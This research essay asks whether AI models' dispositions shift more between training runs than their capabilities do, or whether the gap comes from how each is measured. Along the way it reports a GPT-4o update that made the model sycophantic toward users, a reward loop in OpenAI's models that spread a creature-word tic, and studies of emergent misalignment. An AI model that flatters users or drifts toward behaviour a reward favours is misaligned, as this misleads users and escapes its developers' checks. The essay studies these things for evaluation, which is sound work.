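# Are AI models' dispositions really more sensitive to training details than their capabilities, or do we measure them differently?

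## The claim, and why it might be an artifact

Before releasing a large language model, a company wants to know its capabilities and its dispositions. Its capabilities are what it can do when a skilled user prompts it well and gives it the right tools. Its dispositions, which many papers call propensities, are what it tends to do without being told to, such as flattering the user, refusing a request, or adding a joke to an explanation. Almost any current model can write an insulting poem, but few tend to offer one to somebody who asked for a recipe.

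Many people who work on AI believe that a small change to training will produce a model with about the same capabilities but may give it quite different dispositions. This is the asymmetry claim. The artifact hypothesis is that this contrast comes, wholly or partly, from how researchers measure the two. They usually report a capability as an average over many tasks and a disposition as the rate of one behaviour, and averages tend to be steadier than single rates, whatever is being measured.

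### How developers train and test a model

Training sets a model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong those predictions are. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring rule or another model gives each one a reward, and the next update makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Developers call these later stages post-training.

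A training run is one complete execution of such a procedure, and it yields one model. Every run involves chance in the starting weights, the order of the data and, in reinforcement learning, the responses the model happens to generate. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed differ by luck alone. That luck can have little effect on the loss. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), which proposes a new model design, trained a tiny model of about 5.5 million weights five times, changing only the seed for the starting weights. Three of the runs ended with losses of 2.6242, 2.6265 and 2.6273 on text outside the training set. Across all five, perplexity, which expresses the same loss on another scale, averaged 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046, about a third of one percent of the average.

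Developers mostly test capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items scored by average performance. To test a disposition, a researcher writes prompts, collects the model's responses and calculates the behaviour rate, which is the share of responses that show one defined behaviour. There is no answer key for a behaviour like flattery, so the researcher often has a second model judge each response.

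Capability and disposition scores both contain measurement noise, meaning differences that arise only because the sample of questions, answers or judgments is finite. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) examines this noise in disposition scores for two small models with public weights. Most of it came from the randomness of the tested models and little from the judge, so asking more questions was the way to get a more precise result.

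### Who makes the claim

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, who work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), supplied the general term "path dependence" for how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process and its dynamics. When path dependence is high, a small change in training can alter how the finished model acts in situations that training never covered, whereas when it is low, many different training routes produce much the same model. Hebbar and Hubinger treat variation between random seeds and sensitivity to small changes in the set-up as separate properties, but guess that the two go together.

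They stay mostly agnostic about whether real training has high or low path dependence. But when discussing consistency between laboratories, they add in parentheses that alignment is probably more sensitive than capabilities to changes in the training procedure. If so, a laboratory that loosely copied another's recipe might match the original model's skill but not its good behaviour. That is the whole asymmetry claim, which they base on intuition.

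According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer who posts on X as Roon said that a model's personality can shift with every training run even when the dataset stays the same, because reinforcement learning and other random elements lead each run to a different model. He added that developers struggle to recreate a personality even within one run. OpenAI tries to limit the drift because users grow attached to a particular model's quirks. Roon's remarks cover dispositions but not capabilities.

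Roon's remark was about personality and did not compare it with skills. A commenter on an AI forum who quoted the remark had heard, anecdotally, that other capabilities at the laboratories vary in the same way. This is hearsay and comes without numbers. A reply in the same discussion suggested that early accidents in reinforcement learning can reinforce themselves, because the model trains on responses it has sampled itself. If the few responses that earn a high reward early in a run also happen to open with a joke, the update makes jokes more likely, and later samples contain more of them. The same loop could also favour one way of solving equations over another, so the mechanism alone gives no reason to expect dispositions to vary more than skills.

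OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one disposition that shifted in this self-reinforcing way. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. When the habit grew again with GPT-5.4, investigators found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

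OpenAI traced the creature mentions to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When it compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, the creature versions received higher rewards in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Developers had applied that reward only under the Nerdy setting, but during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which playful responses containing a verbal tic score higher, the model produces the tic more often, and some of those outputs become fine-tuning examples. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

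How the company noticed the problem is relevant to the asymmetry claim. It wrote that other bugs show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric, but this one "crept in subtly". One reward among many had changed a habit across several generations of models without the usual warning signs.

The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears. The reward pushed in one direction throughout training, so the episode shows the effect of steady pressure but not how much results vary between random seeds. The 175% figure is a relative increase in the use of one word, which could still be rare after such a rise. OpenAI did not find the prevalence especially alarming at the time. Nobody counted how often the same models made one particular algebra mistake, so there is no similar measure of capability to compare it with.

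### Three premises

The asymmetry claim can be written as an argument:

1. Small changes in training barely move capability scores (the capability premise).
2. The same changes move dispositions a lot (the disposition premise).
3. Researchers measure capabilities and dispositions in comparable ways (the comparability premise).

From these it follows that dispositions are more sensitive than capabilities to training details.

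The five runs of the tiny model fit the capability premise, though loss is an average over a great many predictions and only a rough guide to any particular skill. Evidence for the disposition premise is more varied. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on differing amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Extra documents about aligned behaviour reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but persisted through post-training. Experiments on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow task, also support the disposition premise.

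These shifts do not always last. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained models on documents about misaligned AI systems between pretraining and post-training. The models became less aligned in tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to vanish after further training taught them to reason before answering. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. How sensitive a disposition looks therefore depends partly on when it is tested.

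Another problem is that these experiments deliberately added a body of documents to pretraining, which is quite different from changing the seed. The resulting fall from 45% to 9% therefore can't be compared directly with the difference of a third of one percent between seeds. The claim is that dispositions are more sensitive than capabilities to the same changes. A fair test would make one change to the training and measure both the capabilities and the dispositions of the resulting models.

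*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) is closer to Roon's remark because it did vary the seed. Researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model to change its response style, using three different seeds, and measured how much more often it gave stereotyped answers than before. The rate rose in all three runs, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, so the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest.

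The disposition appears to depend on chance, but only the largest increase had a confidence interval that excluded zero. When the model was compared on the same 8,139 items before and after fine-tuning, the estimated effect was 1.14 points, with an interval from 0.16 to 2.27, which contains the results of all three seeds. The three models may differ in how readily they stereotype, or they may have much the same tendency and score differently because of measurement noise. According to the paper, three runs are too few to give a stable estimate of the variation between runs.

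### Where the artifact hypothesis bites

Someone who holds the artifact hypothesis can accept all of these numbers but dispute that they are comparable. A benchmark may contain thousands of items, and when a model from a new run answers some better and others worse, the gains and losses largely cancel in the average. A behaviour rate measures a single habit, so no other changes offset a shift in it. A benchmark score and a behaviour rate therefore differ in both the kind of property they measure and how broadly they measure it.

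If the difference comes from the breadth of the tests, results on a single skill should vary between training runs, and results on a broad set of behaviour tests should be stable. There are examples of both. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) used five versions of Pythia-410m, a small research model, that differed only in their random seed. Four learned a grammatical task, identifying which of two people named in a sentence is the recipient of an action, but the fifth had not learned it by the end of training. That failure would barely change an average over many skills.

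In the opposite case, many behaviour tests together look reassuring while one behaviour goes wrong. This happened with an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic, that is, too eager to agree with and flatter its users. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, counts roughly a hundred signals that OpenAI had to check before a release, including capability benchmarks, experts' spot checks, safety evaluations and trials with a small number of real users. OpenAI reported afterwards that its offline evaluations, "especially those testing behavior", had generally looked good. But it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, according to a passage quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

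One seed's failure on one task does not show how often skills go missing, and the GPT-4o update made several changes to the training recipe rather than rerunning the same one. Still, the two cases make it unsafe to take the comparability premise for granted.

The stronger of two versions of the artifact hypothesis is that dispositions and capabilities are equally sensitive to training details, and the apparent difference comes entirely from measurement. If so, one narrow skill and one narrow behaviour should vary about equally from seed to seed once researchers test both with the same number of prompts, put the results on the same scale and subtract the measurement noise. An average over several hundred behaviours should also be about as steady as a benchmark over several hundred skills.

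The weak form of the hypothesis is that the gap is real but current practice exaggerates it. The same matching would then shrink the gap without closing it, and dispositions would still vary more than capabilities whether researchers compared single items with single items or averages with averages. If matching left the gap about as large as before, both forms would be wrong and the asymmetry claim would stand as its supporters state it. Matching could even widen the gap, since measurement can hide variation as well as create it. For example, if a test finds a behaviour in none of 200 responses from each of two models, their scores will be identical even if one model is ten times as likely as the other to produce the behaviour in wider use.

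If the gap is real, developers need to repeat behaviour tests before release after any retraining, however small the change, even if the benchmark score is steady. If the strong form is right, they also need to retest narrow skills one by one, including dangerous ones, because the average would hide changes in those too.

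## What capability, disposition and sensitivity mean when they are measured

Researchers can match measurements of capability and disposition only if they know what each one measures. People often treat a benchmark score as the capability itself, and the rate of a behaviour in a test as the disposition itself. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither number measures the property it stands for, and defines the two properties in a way that makes them easier to compare.

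### Task demands and incentives

A wine glass sitting on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if somebody struck it hard enough. An engineer can measure its fragility by applying more and more force until it breaks. Voudouris and colleagues think that the capabilities and tendencies of AI systems also concern what would happen under certain conditions. To measure one, a researcher holds the model fixed, varies some feature of the situation and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. Voudouris and colleagues write this probability as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π is the features of the situation and θ is the relevant properties of the model.

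On their account, a capability is how behaviour changes with the demands of a task. For arithmetic, the demands might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. A propensity is how behaviour changes with incentives. Their example is a model under pressure to give out instructions that it is supposed to withhold. A researcher could vary how strongly the user justifies the request, how urgent the user's need seems, and whether the prompt hints that somebody is monitoring the conversation, all without making the instructions harder to write.

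Voudouris and colleagues call both properties "dispositions" and use "propensity" for what a model tends to do. Here, "disposition" means only what they call "propensity".

If Voudouris and colleagues are right, a single score gives little information about a model's capabilities or dispositions. They imagine someone with no theory of heat who tries to measure the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in several marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands. Five of the eight indicators react, so the person records a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would raise the number, but so would a different set of indicators. Voudouris and colleagues see the same flaw in a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark. They also point out that benchmarks usually report an average case, while attempts to provoke harmful behaviour usually report a worst case, so the usual numbers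 for capabilities and dispositions differ even before any retraining.

The account's weakness, which its proponents accept, is that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features matter. Some features are also hard to classify as demands or incentives. Telling a model to think step by step does not make a sum harder and offers no obvious incentive, yet it can change the score greatly. Voudouris and colleagues allow for other kinds of feature, such as the time available for deliberation, so the division is not meant to be complete.

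### One scale for both

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn a similar idea into a statistical model. (The two papers share an author, José Hernández-Orallo.) They start from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a test taker answers an item correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

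Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it always rises with ability.

That last feature makes the formula a poor fit for dispositions, since a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item an ideal band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two curves together:

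P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

The probability of success is highest in the middle of the band and falls on both sides. The factor A sets the peak to 1, and a further adjustment steepens the curves for narrow bands so that the probability at either limit stays near one half. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the exam formula, so a capability is the special case of a disposition whose band has no upper limit.

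One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle option is best. They set the ideal band from −3 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion. Suppose retraining makes a model half a unit more risk-averse. With the basic slope a set to 1, their formula gives a drop from 100% to 98% on this item for a model moving from −1 to −0.5, and from 75% to 54% for a model moving from 0.5 to 1. The same shift in disposition lowers the score by 21 points in the second case but only 2 in the first, where it is almost hidden. An arithmetic problem that is far too easy would hide a loss of skill in the same way.

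To find the bands, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, rate each item on a written scale from −3 to +3. Their tests covered a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Each test had about 250 multiple-choice questions, which were easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a bias and not a lack of skill. The researchers tested twelve models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and with seven system prompts that pushed the model to varying degrees towards either end of the scale.

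Without such instructions, estimated risk aversion ranged from −2.79 for Llama 3.2 to 1.10 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For most pairs of model and trait, the correlation between the instructions and the estimate was 0.9 or more, though for one model's introversion it was only 0.12. A disposition measured without instructions is therefore one point in the range that prompting can produce.

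The formula measures capabilities and dispositions in the same form, but not in the same unit. One unit of risk aversion is defined by a written rubric for risk, and it needn't equal one unit of arithmetic ability. The log-odds of success, a(θ − b) in the exam formula, are a more promising basis for comparison. The researchers also didn't retrain any of the models, so their results don't show whether dispositions vary more between training runs than capabilities do.

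### Best effort and usual behaviour

"Capability" usually refers to a model's best effort and "disposition" to its typical behaviour, so the definitions already introduce a difference.

Let s(e) be a model's score under elicitation method e, which might be a plain question, a question with worked examples, or access to a calculator. The model's capability is the highest value of s(e) across all the methods a skilled user might try, and its disposition is the value under ordinary use. Suppose a change in training lowers the score on plain questions by 30 points but leaves the score with worked examples unchanged. If worked examples are the best method, the capability has not changed, and an evaluator will describe the drop as an elicitation problem. If the score instead measured the rate of polite answers to plain questions, the evaluator would describe the same 30-point drop as a change of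 disposition.

A best-effort score can still fall, since a change may damage every method that used to work. But anyone who believes the capability survived can always argue that nobody has found the right prompt yet. Without a limit on the search, the claim that a capability is unchanged is very hard to refute, and the capability premise is partly true by definition.

Work psychologists draw a similar distinction. Maximum performance is what people achieve when they know they are being assessed and try as hard as they can, while typical performance is what they do day to day. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, combined earlier studies and estimated a moderate correlation of 0.42 between the two. Ability was more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance.

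In that research, a worker has both a maximum and a typical level of performance at the same job. AI evaluators tend to measure the maximum for skills and the typical level for behaviours. But skills also have a typical level, such as how often a model gets a sum right when a user types it carelessly, and behaviours have an extreme that strong prompting can bring out. Comparing a model's maximum skill with its typical behaviour therefore mixes the difference between skills and behaviours with the difference between maximum and typical levels.

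A company needs to know the best a model can do, because somebody planning a cyberattack will work hard to get it, and how the model usually behaves, because that is what an ordinary user will meet. This is a good reason to measure the two separately, but it doesn't make the two numbers a fair comparison of how much training details matter.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

A 2023 dispute shows how much this choice matters. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to developers. The paper's first version included a test that asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version of GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost a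 skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that capability and behaviour are different things. They argued that models acquire their capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while fine-tuning is cheap and frequent and can bring out or suppress those capabilities. On this view, capabilities should stay stable while behaviour shifts. This is close to the claim that dispositions are more sensitive to training details than capabilities are, though the split between pretraining and fine-tuning fits less well now that developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

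Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite. The March version's written reasoning listed possible divisors, then asserted that none of them worked without showing any checks. They concluded that the versions were "equally awful" at the task and that only their usual guess had changed.

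Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version had recognised 97.6% of the primes and 70.4% of the composites, so it was not answering "prime" every time.

The difference between the two sets of composites explains much of the disagreement. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that checked only the last digit and called everything else prime would get 67% of the composites and all the primes right, or 84% overall. It would call all of Narayanan and Kapoor's numbers prime. The match does not prove that GPT-4 worked this way, and Chen and colleagues found the reasoning mostly sound in the eight March answers they read. But a last-digit check fits both results, which suggests that by June GPT-4 had lost a shallow ability to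 spot easy cases.

On this reading, GPT-4 did not lose its capability for finding primes, because it never had much of one. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) instead described a skill that needs another prompt to bring it out. The evidence for a hidden skill is better in the study's programming test, which used 50 easy problems. GPT-4's code ran and passed the tests as delivered on 52% of the problems in March but only 10% in June. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Once Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, the June version passed 70%, against 52% for March.

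Their other mathematics test is harder to explain away. It asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. With the same instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and the average length of its answers fell from 2,164 characters to 10. Always giving the most common answer would score about a third, so the March version was not guessing. Without the instruction, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so the loss came from no longer writing out the steps. Another prompt might have made the June version write them out again, but comparing results with and without one instruction could not show that.

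| GPT-4 test in Chen and colleagues | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes and composites identified correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers counted correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that worked as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that worked after clean-up | 52% | 70% |
| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
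| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |

The medical exam score moved by 4.5 points and the opinion survey score by 75, which is consistent with the asymmetry claim. But the scores for happy numbers and working code moved by 48 and 42 points. Those results count against the claim unless the two tests are classed as measures of behaviour, and it is too easy to class them that way after seeing the results.

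A fairer rule would have the evaluator choose a set of prompts, worked examples and clean-up steps in advance, apply all of them to both versions of a model, and count each version's best result as its capability. By that rule, GPT-4's programming improved, but its ability to count happy numbers fell, since the better of the two prompts that Chen and colleagues tried scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction between capability and behavior offers "little comfort" to a user whose prompts have stopped working.

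### Sensitivity, and what counts as a small change

Sensitivity is how much a measured property differs between training runs that differ in one specified way, so a sensitivity figure means little without a description of that difference. The comparison of GPT-4's March and June versions cannot measure sensitivity, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what had changed between them.

Some changes to training are random, such as changing only the seed while keeping the recipe fixed. There is no reason to expect one particular seed to make a model more flattering than another, so the natural measure is the spread of results across many seeds, usually the standard deviation. Other changes, such as a new reward or a new batch of documents, push the model in a particular direction. The natural measure for these is the difference between the average results under the old and new recipes.

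Measuring a directed change therefore takes several runs of each recipe. If a behaviour rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and one model trained on new data scores 5 points higher than one trained on the old data, the difference could easily be due to chance. A disposition might respond strongly to a new reward and hardly at all to the seed, or the reverse, so evidence of one kind of sensitivity does not establish the other.

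Deciding whether a change is small is harder. We could measure its size by how much the developer altered, such as the share of documents replaced, but tiny alterations can have large effects. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit of the starting weights, the smallest possible alteration, produced as much disagreement between two networks' predictions as a completely different seed. He found that this result depended on how long training lasted.

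Another option is to call a change small if it hardly affects the loss or the benchmark scores, but this makes the comparison circular. If researchers select changes that leave capability scores alone and then ask whether capabilities or dispositions moved more, capabilities will look steady whether or not they are. Developers may do this without noticing when they call an update minor because the benchmark scores held up, and are then surprised by a change in personality. It is safer to define the change by what the developer did to the training recipe, and to apply the same change before measuring both properties.

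### Taking out the measurement noise

Even with a clear definition, the observed spread between runs is larger than the real spread because it includes measurement noise. Jordan worked out how to remove this noise for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories.

He trains a network many times with different seeds and records which test items each run gets wrong. For item i, let ε_i be the share of runs that make an error. If errors on different items were independent, like separate coin flips, the variance of the test score between runs would be the sum of ε_i(1 − ε_i) over all n items, divided by n². If some runs really are worse than others, their errors will rise together across many items and the scores will vary by more than that. The excess is the real variation:

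real variance = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)].

Here "real" means a difference that would remain on an endless supply of similar questions.

Jordan applied this to BERT-base and BERT-large, two sizes of an older language model. He fine-tuned each 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Removing the noise lowered these to 0.21 and 2.08. The noise was similar for the two models, at roughly 0.8 points, but it made up about 93% of the variance (the standard deviation squared) for BERT-base and about 14% for BERT-large. BERT-large looked nearly three times as variable as BERT-base before the correction and about ten times as variable after it.

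This is a single narrow skill, and for one of the two models it varied a lot between seeds. The correction can therefore reveal instability in a capability as well as remove false signs of it. Jordan also found that the real spread depends on the test. For 1,000 image classifiers that differed only by seed, it was 0.034 points on the standard test images and 0.257 points on sketches, which were unlike the training photographs.

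The same reasoning applies to behaviour rates, where the samples are often much smaller. If a model shows a behaviour in a share p of n independent responses, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). A rate of 20% measured from 50 responses has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 percentage points. A score of 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.3 points. The difference comes entirely from the sample size, since p(1 − p) is 0.16 in both cases.

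Two models with the same tendency would therefore typically differ by about 8 points on the behaviour test and by less than 2 on the benchmark, because the errors of two scores combine. The raw numbers would make dispositions look over four times as sensitive as capabilities, even though neither differed between the models.

To estimate how much runs really differ, a researcher subtracts the variance due to noise from the variance observed between runs. Suppose several runs, each measured on 50 responses, produce behaviour rates with a standard deviation of 7 points. The observed variance is 49, of which noise contributes 32. The remaining 17 corresponds to a real standard deviation of about 4 points.

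Repeated answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 50 responses spread over five prompts contain less information about the behaviour in general than 50 responses to 50 prompts. For a fixed benchmark, however, 1.3 points is an upper limit on the noise between runs. If every run got the same 800 items right and the same 200 wrong, the formula would still give 1.3 points, though the score would never change. Jordan's method accounts for this by working item by item.

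The precision of the corrected figure also depends on the number of runs. Jordan could estimate a standard deviation to within a few percent with 1,000 runs, but with five, a common number for expensive models, the estimate is uncertain by roughly a third even without measurement noise.

### Variation within one model

A disposition score can also change a good deal without retraining. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, presents PERSIST, a test framework that repeatedly gives models personality questionnaires under slightly different conditions. The researchers used two standard questionnaires, with 44 and 27 statements that the model rates from 1 to 5, and versions rewritten to suit a language model. They shuffled the questions into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each.

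In the shuffling experiment, the models always chose the most probable next word, so that any differences would come from the order of the questions and not from random sampling. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Asking models to reason before they answered mostly increased the variation, and rewriting the questions to suit a language model did not reduce it.

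These are differences between one model's answers to the same questions, so they don't measure how much training runs differ, though they can easily be mistaken for differences between runs. If a researcher tests one model with the questions in one order and its retrained successor with them in another, part of any gap will be due to the order. Researchers can avoid this by testing every model with the same large set of orders and wordings and comparing the averages. A questionnaire also records how a model describes itself, which may not match what it does.

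Capability scores also depend on how prompts are worded. Tosato and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between prompts with the same meaning. Reporting only the best result from several prompts removes much of this variation from a capability score, but it would distort a disposition score, which is meant to capture how a model usually behaves across the different ways people phrase things.

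## What averaging does to a score

Even if every score were exact, a benchmark covering 50 skills would tend to vary less between training runs than the rate of one behaviour, because gains in some skills would partly cancel losses in others. The cancellation is weaker when the skills rise and fall together. Subtracting measurement noise is therefore not enough to make a benchmark score comparable with a behaviour rate.

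### The spread of an average

Suppose a benchmark averages k skills with equal weight. Let s be the standard deviation of each skill's true score across runs that differ only in their seed, and let r be the correlation between any two skills across those runs. If r is 0, a run that is unusually good at algebra is no more likely than any other to be good at translation. If r is 1, all the skills rise and fall together.

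The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Each of the k skills contributes s², and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes rs². Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides the variance by k²:

variance of the average = [ks² + k(k − 1)rs²]/k² = s²[r + (1 − r)/k].

The standard deviation of the average is therefore s√(r + (1 − r)/k).

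If a benchmark averages 50 skills that each vary by 10 points between runs, its score varies by 1.4 points when the correlation between skills (r) is 0, by 3.4 points when r is 0.1 and by 7.1 points when r is 0.5. A single behaviour rate with the same 10-point spread would look about seven times as sensitive as the benchmark when r is 0, three times when r is 0.1 and 1.4 times when r is 0.5, even though it is exactly as sensitive as each skill.

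Adding skills shrinks (1 − r)/k towards zero but doesn't change r. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 50 skills to an unlimited number lowers the spread only from 3.4 points to 3.2. Averaging reduces the variation specific to each skill but not the variation the skills share. This also holds when the skills have unequal spreads, with the average variance in place of s² and the average covariance in place of rs².

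Averaging can hide a large change. If one skill out of 50 drops by 30 points and the rest don't change, the benchmark score falls by 0.6 points, well within the 1.4 points that independent random variation would produce.

### Fifty small models

Measuring how far skills move together requires training the same model many times. The most useful public set of such runs comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). The original Pythia research models had one training run at each size. *PolyPythias* added nine runs with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, giving ten seeds per size and 50 models in all. Each seed changed the starting weights and the way the training documents were mixed into batches, but not the documents themselves.

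The researchers tested the models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On four of them, no model did better than guessing, so steady scores there are not evidence that a skill is stable. The other four covered school science (two tests), everyday physical reasoning, and predicting the last word of a passage. For each model size, accuracy on these four was generally consistent across seeds. The researchers called a run an outlier if its accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, and found only two, both at 410 million weights. Both had sudden spikes in the loss during training, and statistics of their weights began to diverge from those of the other runs long before their scores dropped.

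Steady accuracy did not mean that the models gave the same answers. The researchers compared each model's individual answers with those of the seed-0 model of the same size, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which the two models agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By the end of training it was about 0.5. On a test with four options, if both models spread their answers evenly, chance agreement is 25% and a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62% of the questions. Two such models can still get the same score, provided each answers correctly about as many of the questions that the other gets wrong.

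These disagreements are real differences between the models rather than an effect of random sampling, because the evaluation compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, and these stay the same if the test is repeated. But they are differences on individual questions, and a model that gets a fact right that its twin gets wrong doesn't necessarily have a better grasp of science. Agreement is also a poor guide to skill. It was higher, about 0.7, early in training when the models were still bad at the tests, probably because they all gave the same wrong answers.

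The asymmetry claim depends on skills broader than one question but narrower than a whole benchmark, and the paper offers some evidence about r for these skills. For each model size, van der Wal and colleagues rescaled accuracy on the four usable tasks so that each had a standard deviation of 1 across seeds, averaged the four, and reported the variance of that average. If the tasks varied independently, the variance would be about 0.25. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 for the four smaller sizes and was 0.98 for the largest, which had the two failed runs. Solving the formula for r with k = 4 and s = 1 gives correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for the smaller sizes and 0.97 for the largest.

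This is some evidence against the artifact hypothesis. If r is at least 0.4, averaging over 50 tasks like these would still leave more than 60% of a single task's spread, so the breadth of the benchmark would explain only a modest part of any gap. In these models, whole-task scores are steady mainly because each one already averages over many questions. The estimates are rough because they rest on ten seeds per size and two of the four tasks are about science. Narrower skills may share less of their variation than whole tasks do, and some vary considerably between runs. At the largest size, two bad runs lowered scores on all four tasks, and averaging across tasks did not hide the drop, as the formula predicts for shared variation.

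Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias in the same 50 models. One test presents pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and counts how often the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability. Another uses simple templates and counts how often the model rates a male word such as "man" as more probable than a female one. A third checks whether words agree in gender, which is closer to grammar than to prejudice. Early in training, as the models learned gender agreement, they shifted suddenly towards male words. The bias measures varied widely between seeds, and the researchers suspect the cause is unreliable tests with too few or badly written items, rather than real differences in bias.

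This is close to a like-for-like comparison. Both kinds of test compare models that differ by seed. Both also use fixed options and need no judge, so the scoring cannot add noise to only one kind. Taken at face value, the result favours the asymmetry claim, since skills stayed steady across seeds while a tendency varied.

The researchers suggest that the tests may be unreliable, which would make the same result evidence for the artifact hypothesis, but they did not test this. They could have checked it with Jordan's noise correction, and anyone still could because the models are public, though with ten seeds the answer would be uncertain by about a quarter. Without that correction, nobody knows whether the bias scores differ because the models differ.

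The comparison would have other limits even without the noise. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and none went through post-training, when developers try to instil habits such as refusing harmful requests. A preference for male words learned from pretraining text may not behave like sycophancy, which depends heavily on later rewards. The study also varied only the seed, so it gives no evidence of how either property responds to a new reward or dataset.

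### The same dispute about people

Psychologists argued over a similar contrast half a century ago. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed research, going back to studies of schoolchildren in the 1920s, on whether people behave consistently across situations. Correlations between single behaviours in different situations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so a child's conscientiousness in one setting did little to predict it in another. Mischel concluded that the idea of broad personality traits was untenable, "with the possible exception of intelligence".

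That exception separates an ability from dispositions, much as the asymmetry claim does. An intelligence test adds up answers to many questions, while the disputed behaviours were often single acts, so part of the contrast may have come from comparing a long test with a very short one.

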